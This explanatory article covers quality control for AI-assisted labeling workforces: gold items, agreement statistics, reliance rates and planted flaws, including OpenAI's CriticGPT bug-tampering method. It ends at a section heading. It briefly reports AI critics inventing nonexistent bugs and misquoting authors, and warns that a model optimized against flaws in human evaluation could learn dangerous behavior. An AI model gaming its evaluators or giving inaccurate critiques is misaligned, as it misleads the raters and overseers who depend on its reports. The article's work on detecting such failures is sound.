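# Quality control and accuracy auditing of AI-assisted annotation workforces

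## How assisted labeling works and what an audit has to measure

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater judges an item, such as one chatbot answer or a pair of answers to the same question, and records a verdict, called a label. Companies use labels to train and test models. In a growing share of this work, an AI system, called the assistant, proposes a verdict or writes a critique before the rater begins. A critique is a list of the flaws the assistant finds in the item.

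Quality control of AI-assisted labeling mainly means finding out how many of the finished labels are wrong, and why. The assistant makes this harder because a wrong label may come from the rater's own misjudgment or from an assistant's mistake that the rater accepted, and these need different remedies.

### Who the raters are and what they label

Many raters work through intermediaries. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At OpenAI, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less flattering, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the news site 404 Media. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal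 document that Cox (2026) describes in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

The most common task is the preference judgment, in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Another is factual checking. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters research single sentences from a chatbot's answers and decide whether each was accurate. The raters came from an online pool filtered for general competence but not tested for fact-checking skill. Code review draws on a different workforce. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to find errors in model-written programs. These contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language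 Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example.

Preference labels reach the chatbot by way of a reward model, a second model that learns to give each answer a score. The usual method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer i has a hidden strength p_i, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

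P(i > j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as p = e^r gives a score r that can take any value, and the probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

If the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, it predicts that a judge will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded preferences as probable as possible. It treats a mistaken label the same as a correct one, so the mistake pushes the worse answer's score up and the better answer's score down. Engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. McAleese and colleagues warn that a model strongly optimized against systematic flaws in human evaluation could learn dangerous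 behavior.

Labels that score a system work more simply. A company reports the share of answers that its raters marked accurate. Errors inflate this score when raters pass more bad answers than they fail good ones. If the two numbers are equal, the errors cancel out and the score is correct even though individual labels are wrong.

### From item to delivered label

In the fact-checking task, for example, each item is a sentence that a chatbot wrote in answer to a user. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about what they show, and rates the claims and then the whole sentence. The task designer decides how much of this the rater sees, from only the quotations to everything, including a verdict with a confidence percentage.

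Other operations put the suggestion directly into the form. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, showed them a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control which were wrong. In the code-review study, the assistant, CriticGPT, filled in the contractor's critique beforehand. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. They had to delete some because CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that did not exist. In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), working at Meta, proposed building AI models into the company's annotation workflow, arguing that purely human annotation is often slow and uneven.

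Once the rater has recorded a verdict, the operation has to decide what to do with it. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing the next step, distinguishes five options. The operation can accept the label, or ask another human or AI judge to pass or fail it without changing it. It can have someone label the item afresh and replace the old label if the new one differs. It can also send the item to arbitration for a final ruling, or leave it unresolved. Each option costs something, and most labels in a large project get the cheapest one.

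*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes a basic scheme, drawn from older literature, in which a requester publishes tasks through a platform, workers produce outputs, and someone checks them before they go back to the requester. The survey defines quality as the extent to which an output meets the requester's expectations. This is a looser standard than correctness, because if the requester asks for a certain level of agreement between raters, a batch can reach that level and still contain many wrong labels.

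The operation supplies the assistant in this pipeline and permits raters to use it. Many operations forbid every other AI tool. Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI training, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed doing so. Under the internal rules he obtained, the ban also covers contractors who review other contractors' work, and they may not use even the writing aid Grammarly or machine translation. The distinction matters to an auditor because an operation can store what its own assistant proposed for each item and compare it with what the rater submitted. When a rater pastes the item into an outside chatbot, the operation has no such record, and the label looks like independent human judgment.

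### Accuracy, agreement and reliability

Accuracy, agreement and reliability are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference label, which is the answer the auditor treats as correct, usually because experts set it. Agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Daniel and colleagues call this consistency and list it separately from accuracy. Reliability, in measurement theory, is whether the same procedure would produce the same labels if it were run again with other raters or in another month. Auditors mostly infer reliability from agreement because few operations can afford to run a whole project twice.

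Agreement between raters can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two raters each judge correctly on 90% of items with two possible verdicts, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), for a total of 82%. Now suppose both raters copy an assistant that is also right on 90% of items. They agree on every item, so agreement rises by 18 percentage points while accuracy stays at 90%. The procedure is also perfectly reliable as long as the assistant doesn't change.

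Real raters shift toward a shared suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the labels that a group of raters settled on overlapped far more with a language model's labels when the raters had seen those labels first. Beck and colleagues point out that earlier studies often judged AI-suggested labels by the agreement between raters, which can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Yang and colleagues show that agreement can mislead even without an AI assistant. In their example, the initial label favors the longer of two answers, and two successive reviewers confirm it. The second confirmation adds evidence if the reviewers judged independently, but if both are biased toward long answers, they would have confirmed the label whether or not it was right. A system that counts each confirmation as new evidence would then assign more and more confidence to a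 label that may be wrong.

Raters who often disagree can also produce good labels when their answers are combined. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted individuals were right on 75.1% of the sentences, while the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

All of this assumes that a correct answer exists, as it does for the emissions tables. That is less certain for preference labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments people make under particular instructions, often in a hurry and about ambiguous cases, so two reasonable raters may differ. It adds that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. For such items, an accuracy figure measures agreement with whoever set the reference labels, so it can be no more reliable than those labels.

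### The four cases

When an assistant proposes a verdict, it is either right or wrong, and the rater either follows it or overrules it. That gives four cases. Following a right verdict and overruling a wrong one both produce a correct label. Following a wrong verdict is an adopted mistake, and the habit behind it is over-reliance. Overruling a right verdict is under-reliance. Beck and colleagues count the same four cases and turn the two failures into rates, each with its own denominator:

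- undercorrection = wrong suggestions that the rater accepted / all wrong suggestions
- overcorrection = right suggestions that the rater rejected / all right suggestions

The separate denominators matter because a good assistant makes few mistakes, so a rater who accepts all of them may still have high overall accuracy.

Overruling a wrong verdict necessarily gives the right one when there are only two options, but a rater who has to supply a figure or write a comment can replace one error with another. A rater who ends up with the assistant's wrong verdict might also have reached it alone, so Jain and colleagues use the term over-reliance only when raters do worse with the assistant than without it on the items it gets wrong. This precaution is sensible because, among the harder sentences in their study, unassisted raters were wrong on 38.5% of those that the assistant had misjudged.

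### A worked example

An operation must mark 10,000 chatbot answers as acceptable or flawed. Its AI assistant proposes the right verdict on 90% of them. Raters keep 95% of the right verdicts and overturn 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Assistant right (9,000) | Assistant wrong (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater follows | 8,550 correct labels | 700 adopted mistakes |
| Rater overrules | 450 wrong overrulings | 300 correct labels |

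Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, or 88.5%. A rater who copied every AI verdict would have scored 90%. The remaining 11.5% of labels are wrong, with 7 points from AI mistakes the rater accepted and 4.5 points from correct AI verdicts the rater overruled.

The figures are invented but plausible. Participants in the emissions study caught 82% of wrong suggestions that contained a slip such as a swapped digit, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions, so an overturn rate of about 30% is what one might expect for subtle errors. Real raters can also be less accurate than their assistant. The DeepMind fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and people who used it across the full set were more accurate than people without it, but no more accurate than the fact-checker alone.

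Careful reading can lower the score, as the two columns show. The raters are six times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict (30%) as a right one (5%), so they can tell the two apart to some degree. But right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the raters spoil 450 correct labels (left column) and fix only 300 wrong ones (right column). To beat copying, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. That threshold rises as the assistant improves. If the assistant were right on 95% of answers and the raters behaved as before, final accuracy would rise to 91.75%, but the shortfall against copying would grow from 1.5 points to 3.25.

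This doesn't make copying a good policy. The copied labels contain all 1,000 of the assistant's mistakes, which are likely to follow a pattern that a reward model can learn. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-filled annotation led to more systematic errors than unaided labeling did. We also don't know from the example how accurate the raters would have been on their own. They might have scored well below 88.5%.

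It does show how little an operation can learn from its ordinary records. From those, it would know that raters followed the assistant on 9,250 items and overruled it on 750. Accuracy would have been 97.5% if all 750 overrulings had been justified and 82.5% if none had. The follow rate is 92.5% in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence about which verdicts were right.

Each kind of check supplies a different piece of that evidence. Gold items, which have a reference label and are mixed unannounced into normal work, measure accuracy on a chosen set. Seeded flaws measure how often raters catch errors the operation planted. Agreement statistics compare raters with one another, while reliance measures compare their labels with the assistant's verdicts. Copying detection looks for labels that no person judged, and adjudication examines items where a rater and a critique conflict.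 Random re-checking of finished work estimates the total number of wrong labels, which is 1,150 in this example.

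## Test items with known answers

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes gold items as the most common quality check in crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people online for small tasks. Researchers developed most of the method for raters who judge alone. An AI assistant changes what a score on gold items means, because a rater can earn a high score without judging anything.

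### From choosing items to removing raters

A good gold item has one clear answer and looks like the rest of the work. Checco and colleagues add two requirements from earlier work at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower. The correct answers should be spread evenly across the options, so that nobody can score well by always picking the same one, and a rater should rarely or never see the same gold item twice. The set should also be small, because experts have to label it and the operation pays raters for answers that give it no new labels. But a smaller set makes items repeat more often, and raters can exploit the repetition.

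Experts then set the reference labels. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI judges, a trained in-house team scored chatbot answers, and a second, more expert team labeled a random sample of 210 of them. The two teams agreed on 91% of labels on average, and on more than 84% for every quality scored. The researchers took this as evidence that their raters understood the guidelines about as well as the more expert team, though it doesn't show which team was right where they disagreed.

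The next step is to mix the gold items into normal work. *Quality Control Features*, part of the documentation for Potato, a program for running labeling projects, describes a typical setup in which the software inserts one gold item after every 20 or so normal ones and records the result without telling the rater. Potato handles attention checks separately. These are items with instructions to select a particular option, so they catch raters who aren't reading but not those who read carefully and judge badly.

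Finally, the operation sets a threshold and acts on it. In Potato's example, the software flags any rater whose accuracy is below 70% after ten gold items. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining raters and filtering out bad data as common responses to poor work. *Play Favorites* removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo their work. When Potato blocks a rater for failing attention checks, however, it keeps the labels that rater has already finished unless the operator changes a setting.

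### Programmatic and visible gold

Expert labeling is the main cost of gold, and in 2011 David Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower described a way to avoid much of it, which they called programmatic gold. A program alters records whose correct answers are known so that the answers change predictably. For example, if a record pairs a shop with its real telephone number, the program can swap in a different number to create a test item with the answer "wrong number". One verified record can yield many test items, and the alterations can target mistakes that raters often make. Later automated methods, including planting errors in chatbot answers, build on the same idea.

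Other researchers used gold items to teach raters. With visible gold, the rater learns after submitting an answer that the item was a test, and sees the correct answer. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and scored each box by how much it overlapped with the correct one. The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold, 75.5 when workers received feedback on a gold item at regular intervals, and 79.3 with a version that tested weak workers more often, displayed their running accuracy, and paid bonuses or blocked them according to it. Neither paying more for crowded photographs nor splitting the work into smaller pieces improved on the baseline.

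### How many gold items are enough

Suppose a rater gets 18 of 20 gold items right. The score is 90%, but the rater's true accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers over an unlimited supply of similar items, may be quite different. If the rater has the same chance a of getting each item right, and the items are independent, the probability of exactly x correct answers out of n is

P(x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × a^x × (1 − a)^(n − x).

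A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%, the 95% confidence interval. A rater whose true accuracy is 68.3% would get 18 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and a rater whose true accuracy is 98.8% would get 18 or fewer right equally rarely.

Thresholds based on so few items misclassify many people. Under the rule of 70% after ten items, a rater with a true accuracy of 80% has a 12% chance of failing, and a rater with a true accuracy of 60% has a 38% chance of passing. Someone who guesses at random between two options passes 17% of the time.

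For larger samples, a simple approximation gives the number of gold items needed to estimate accuracy to within a margin m, with 95% confidence:

n ≈ a(1 − a) × (1.96 / m)².

To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points, an operation needs about 384 gold items per rater. If one item in 20 is gold, each rater must label about 7,700 items in total to reach that number. This is impractical for slow work. Contractors in OpenAI's code-review study spent fifty minutes per example, and at that rate 384 gold items would take 320 hours. Operations can pool results across raters to measure a whole team's accuracy, but the pooled figure won't show which raters are weak.

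*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used human judges to evaluate longer AI-generated texts. It found that researchers very rarely calculated in advance how large a sample they needed, or reported how certain their results were.

A well-known rule of thumb puts the number much lower, at the square root of the number of items a rater answers. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, and it depends on several assumptions. The operation wants to estimate a quantity such as a price, and each rater's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. The operation first estimates each rater's bias as the average error on k gold items. It then subtracts that bias from the rater's other answers and averages the corrected answers of the r raters who saw each normal item. The expected squared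 error of the average is

(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Adding gold items shrinks the second factor, but if each rater answers ℓ items in total, only ℓ − k remain for normal work, and r falls in proportion. The best compromise minimizes (1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is close to √ℓ. A rater who answers 100 items should therefore see nine or ten gold items.

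The best number of gold items rises to about √(2ℓ) if raters have no bias but differ in how noisy they are, and to about √(3ℓ) if they differ in both bias and noise. An operation needs fewer gold items if it estimates the biases and the true values together, because answers on normal items then help to score the raters. That only works if the statistical model fits. In a simulation where the model wrongly ignored raters' biases, the best number of gold items rose to almost half of the items each rater answered.

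Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested the rule on real data. It worked well for 386 people predicting the results of American football games. For 155 students estimating the prices of household goods, it gave a value that was somewhat too low, but this reduced accuracy only slightly. The price data also show why gold is useful. Every student tended to guess too low, and comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this.

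The square-root rule is designed to make combined answers accurate, not to measure any one rater's accuracy precisely. For 400 items it gives about 20 gold items, and a rater who answers 18 of those 20 correctly would still have an accuracy interval of 68% to 99%. The formula also does not apply directly to verdicts such as "acceptable" or "flawed", which have no numerical bias to subtract. It assumes that raters' random errors are independent, which is unlikely to hold when raters see the same assistant's suggestions.

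All these calculations treat a rater's accuracy as fixed, but raters can adjust their effort to the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass a gold test, and raters who choose how much effort to make. If effort were fixed, the variance in whether a good rater passes would shrink exponentially as the company added gold items. But when careful work passes almost every time, a strategic rater can save effort by aiming just above the threshold, where the result stays uncertain. The variance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so four times as many items cut it by only a little more than half. The theorem assumes perfectly strategic raters, and real ones may be less so, but it suggests that adding gold items has less effect on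 a paid workforce than textbook formulas predict.

### Gold for preference judgments

Test items with known answers, or gold items, are hardest to choose for preference judgments, because many pairs of answers have no correct winner. Liu, Cai and colleagues give the example of two chatbot answers on the history of the bed, both reasonable and similar in content. A rater could pick either one with or without careful thought. The researchers conclude from their model that gold items need nearly certain answers, and that they should have the same format as normal items and come from the same distribution, so that raters treat the two kinds alike.

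Their method finds such items by using a reward model to estimate, for each pair, the probability P that people would prefer the first answer. The model's certainty is |P − ½|, the distance from an even split, and the pairs with the highest certainty become candidates for gold. The researchers tested this on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates.

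To test the result, they recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For half the participants, these were gold items that the reward model had selected. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, as in a standard attention check. Anyone who answered both tests correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

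| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, for raters who passed | For raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, but the experiment was small, with 45 people per condition and only seven scored items each. The researchers chose those items for their clear answers, so the experiment didn't test whether gold predicts accuracy on difficult pairs. Difficult pairs require the most skill, and a set of clear-cut gold items leaves them out, so a rater's gold score will usually be higher than their accuracy on the whole job.

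### How raters find out which items are gold

Raters who know which items are gold can pass a gold test without doing the rest of the work. Checco and colleagues showed that a group of raters can identify the gold items by counting how often each item appears across the group. Under CrowdFlower's default settings, each new rater took a quiz of ten gold items and then saw pages of ten items, one of them gold. Three raters labeled each normal item. If a job has 100 gold items, then by the time 50 raters have finished the quiz and one page, each gold item has appeared 5.5 times on average, while no normal item has appeared more than three times.

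The researchers designed a browser plugin to automate the counting. It turns each item on the screen into a short digital fingerprint and sends the fingerprint to a shared server, without revealing the item's text or the rater's identity. Similar items have similar fingerprints, so the server can also detect programmatic gold that differs only in a detail. The server groups the fingerprints, counts how often each group has appeared, and shows the rater how likely each item is to be gold.

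They then simulated the attack on the records of real jobs. In one, 336 raters had sorted sentences from political texts by policy area. With gold at a realistic 4.4% of the items, raters using the plugin could finish in about a fifth of the original time once the server had collected enough data. They would answer about two in ten items carefully and still stay above the 70% threshold on average. In a larger job, raters would have saved about half the time. Both simulations assume that every rater uses the plugin. The same researchers noted in a follow-up, *An Attack Scheme on Gold Questions in Crowdsourcing* (2020), that the saving would be negligible if only one in ten did.

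The follow-up also tested whether workers would neglect the unmarked items. In an experiment with 244 workers, some saw a marker on every gold item while they classified customer reviews of shoes and clothes. They spent more time on the marked items than workers without the marker did, but they were no less accurate on the rest. After the first three pages, their accuracy on the unmarked items was 92%, compared with 64% for workers without the marker. The researchers suggest that the workers were under less stress because they knew when they were being tested. Since the employer provided the plugin, they may also have behaved better than they would with a secret tool. The experiment shows that raters who can recognize gold items don't always cheat, but an operation can't rely on that.

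The countermeasures are mostly expensive. Raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% makes the attack take longer to work, but Checco and colleagues estimate that it would add 54% to the cost of the job. Having more raters label each normal item makes gold stand out less, but it also adds cost and has limited benefit. In the follow-up, always serving the gold item that raters had seen least often brought no significant improvement. An operation can look for people who answer normal items much faster than gold, but this may also penalize honest raters who recognize a gold item and slow down. Programmatically generated gold helps if the items differ enough to defeat the fingerprinting.

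The researchers most favor keeping raters longer. A stable workforce takes fewer entry quizzes, so each gold item appears less often. Companies with long-term contractors benefit from this, but they need many more distinct gold items. If one item in 20 is a gold item, someone who labels 10,000 items needs 500 different gold items.

Visible gold is especially easy to share, because the feedback screen shows the rater which items were tests. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge this but also point out that a rater who can see the official answer can object when it is wrong.

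### When the reference label is wrong

Reference labels contain errors too, and those errors lower the scores of good raters. Suppose a share w of the reference labels is wrong, each item has two possible verdicts, and a rater with true accuracy a makes mistakes independently of the experts. The rater's measured accuracy is

(1 − w) × a + w × (1 − a).

The second term covers the cases where the rater and the reference label are both wrong and therefore match. With 5% of reference labels wrong, a rater who is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and a perfect rater scores 95%. An operation with a strict threshold could remove raters because their correct answers differ from wrong reference labels.

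Potato's dashboard shows which gold items raters miss most often. An expert should recheck any item that otherwise strong raters get wrong, because the item may be too hard or ambiguous, or its reference label may be mistaken. This check doesn't catch mistakes that most raters share with the experts, because the scores look normal.

Some operations create reference labels from agreement between raters, which makes shared mistakes in those labels more likely. Potato can promote an item to gold when, for example, three raters have given it the same label. It doesn't count AI raters' votes because, according to its documentation, tools that rely on the same data make the same mistakes, and a few of them could put a shared error into the answer key before anyone had looked at the item. This exclusion doesn't cover human raters who have all seen the same AI suggestion, and Potato can fill in the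 form with a model's prediction before the rater starts. If three people accept the same wrong prediction, the item can become gold with the wrong answer, and the software will then mark down later raters who get it right. Operations that use an AI assistant should therefore have experts set reference labels without seeing its suggestions.

### What an assistant does to the score

When raters work with an assistant, their score on gold items depends heavily on how often the assistant happens to be right on those particular items. In the running example, the assistant is right on 90% of normal items, and raters keep 95% of its right verdicts and overturn 30% of its wrong ones. If g is the share of gold items that the assistant gets right, such a rater scores

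0.95 × g + 0.30 × (1 − g).

A rater who copies every verdict scores exactly g.

| Share of gold items the assistant gets right | Copier's score | Careful rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 94.35% |
| 90%, as in normal work | 90% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

On a gold set that is easy for the assistant, the careful rater appears almost six percentage points more accurate than in normal work, but the copier still scores higher. On a gold set where the assistant is wrong half the time, the careful rater scores 12.5 points higher than the copier, but both score far below their accuracy on normal items. The ranking switches when the assistant's accuracy on the gold set (g) is about 86%. Two operations using different gold sets could therefore test the same two raters and disagree about which one to dismiss.

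Common ways of choosing gold items lead to the case in the first row of the table. Experts prefer items with obvious answers, and a good assistant usually gets those right. The method of Liu, Cai and colleagues goes further by picking the items an AI model is most certain about. This makes sense when people work alone, but for assisted raters it removes most of the cases where the assistant would mislead them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used comprehension checks on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed. Such checks can confirm that people understand the task and still miss a shift in their labels toward the AI's.

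The remedy is to divide the gold items into two strata, according to whether the assistant's verdict matches the reference label, and to score each rater separately in each. The copier gets 100% where the assistant is right and 0% where it is wrong, while the careful rater gets 95% and 30%, respectively. Apart from sampling error, these scores don't depend on how many gold items are in each stratum.

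To estimate accuracy in normal work, the operation weights the two scores by how often the assistant is right there. Suppose the careful rater answers 200 gold items, half from each group, and gets 95 right in one and 30 in the other. The raw score is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. The weighted estimate is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%,

which is the rater's real accuracy. The same calculation gives the copier 90%, and only the separate scores reveal that the copier catches none of the assistant's mistakes.

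An equal split provides enough items where the assistant is wrong, which are rare in normal work. With 200 gold items in the natural proportions, the assistant would be wrong on only 20, and the estimate of the share of mistakes the rater catches would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 such items, the margin falls to about 9 points, while the margin for overall accuracy grows only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9 points. If the assistant were right on 99% of the gold items, only two of the 200 would test whether the rater catches mistakes. If gold items make up 5% of raters' work, the equal split raises the share of wrong suggestions they see only from 10% to 12%.

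The weighted estimate depends on the assistant's accuracy in normal work, which the operation has to measure on a random sample of normal items. If the assistant is right on 85% of them instead of 90%, the rater's accuracy is 85.25%, more than three points below the estimate. The operation must also sort the gold items again whenever it updates the assistant, since a new version will make different mistakes.

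The mistakes in the gold set must also resemble the ones the assistant makes in normal work. Participants in the emissions study caught simple slips far more often than errors that broke a definition. If the gold set contained only simple slips and the careful rater caught 82% of them, as those participants did, the weighted estimate would be 93.7% instead of 88.5%.

A different problem arises when the experts make the same mistakes as the assistant. Suppose they miss a fifth of the assistant's errors, or 2% of all items. Those items are then scored as if the assistant were right. The copier's estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the careful rater's rises only from 88.5% to 89.3%, because the scoring counts some of that rater's valid corrections as mistakes.

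The main practical obstacle to stratified gold is the cost of expert labeling. The assistant in the example is wrong on one item in ten, so experts would have to label about 1,000 items to find 100 of its real mistakes. If it were right 99% of the time, they would have to label about 10,000. As the assistant improves, an operation has more reason to plant errors instead of searching for real ones.

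## Planting known flaws to see what raters miss

An expert who writes a reference label for a long program or essay has to look for everything wrong with it, and can't be sure of having found it all. Planting a flaw avoids most of that search. Someone makes one part of a finished answer wrong and records the change. The operation can then check whether the rater reports that flaw, even if nobody knows what other flaws the answer has.

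The method comes from software testing. Around 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known bugs in programs to motivate programmers and measure how well they search for bugs. He took the idea from radar stations, where fake aircraft on the screen kept operators alert. Weinberg admitted that invented bugs would be less realistic than invented aircraft, and this lack of realism is still the method's main weakness.

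Seeded flaws measure only what raters miss. A rater who rejected every item would catch every flaw, so an operation also has to count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on four copies of each of 30 research papers, three with planted errors and one unaltered. The researchers still had to check the complaints about the unaltered copy, because a published paper may have mistakes of its own. Most of the AI reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%.

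If the form asks only whether an answer is acceptable or flawed, a rater who rejects it over a trivial point gets credit for catching a serious flaw they never saw. Asking raters to mark the faulty passage and explain the problem prevents this.

### In the item or in the critique

A flaw planted in the item tests the rater and the assistant together, because the assistant critiques the altered item and may or may not mention the flaw. Suppose raters report 80 of 100 planted flaws, and the critiques had already mentioned 75. If the raters kept all 75, they found only 5 of the 25 that the critiques missed. The overall catch rate of 80% looks good and doesn't show this weakness, so the operation needs to store the critiques to detect it.

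A flaw planted in the critique tests how the rater handles the assistant's mistakes. The operation can add a false claim, such as a report of a bug that isn't in the program, and see whether the rater deletes it. It can also remove a true comment and see whether the rater finds the problem unaided. The missing comment is harder to catch because it doesn't direct the rater to a passage to check, as a false claim does. The rater will notice the flaw only by reading the whole item as if there were no critique.

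False claims make a fair test only if they resemble the assistant's real mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes some of these mistakes. For this 2026 study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert described an AI reviewer that misquoted the author and then called the misquoted claim incorrect. Another found that the AI had treated sentences about different parts of a process as contradictory. An operation could plant similar errors by slightly altering a quotation or by pairing two sentences that only seem to conflict.

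The best evidence on missing comments comes from an experiment in which the AI left out flaws on its own. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. The issues included duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, but no bugs that made a program crash, because those would have been too easy to find. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

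ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. Those who received the complete list of planted issues usually reported everything on it. The developers could evidently recognize issues that were pointed out to them, but with ChatGPT's partial list they found few others. They also commented on fewer lines with ChatGPT's review, 371 different lines across 24 reviews, compared with 484 across 24 reviews by developers working alone.

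This experiment was small and used a model that is now old, and a better assistant would leave out less. The result still matters, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, cites it as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments.

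### How OpenAI planted bugs

The best-known use of seeded flaws in AI training is the 2024 CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues, who called the procedure tampering. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT had written. In one example, the original code made a list of separate empty lists. The edited version looked almost the same but filled the list with references to a single empty list, so changing one entry changed them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

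Next, the contractor checked that the bug was hard to find by having an AI critic review the program three times. At least one of the three critiques was supposed to miss the bug. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. The team replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project.

Finally, the same contractor compared critiques of the altered program and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug. One came from the contractor's own description. Contractors tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so an operation that copies the method should have someone else do the scoring.

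Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On programs with planted bugs, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On programs with natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time, so a test on planted bugs alone would have exaggerated the critic's advantage.

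Planted bugs also made raters agree more often. Two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for poorly rated code taken from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more when the code contained a planted bug and they could see a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug, which is a question of fact, than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained without any tampered programs did much worse, and the researchers suspect the less consistent ratings were the cause.

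A planted flaw is useless as a test if people can recognize it from traces of the editing. To check, the researchers trained AI classifiers to distinguish tampered code from good code. Small classifiers did poorly, so the edits probably left no simple sign such as unusual formatting. Larger ones did steadily better, but they may have been recognizing the bugs rather than traces of editing. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

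The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to find. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on tampered programs, learned not to report many kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. Raters trained on planted flaws might likewise get better at finding those kinds and neglect the rest.

The study's natural bugs were not a fair sample of natural errors either. An earlier rater had already noticed each one, so the set excluded whatever raters tend to overlook. OpenAI's later work has the same limit. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested a newer code reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and acknowledged that this couldn't show whether any new findings were correct. Researchers can plant flaws where raters don't usually look, but only if they think of those places.

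### Flaws written by AI models

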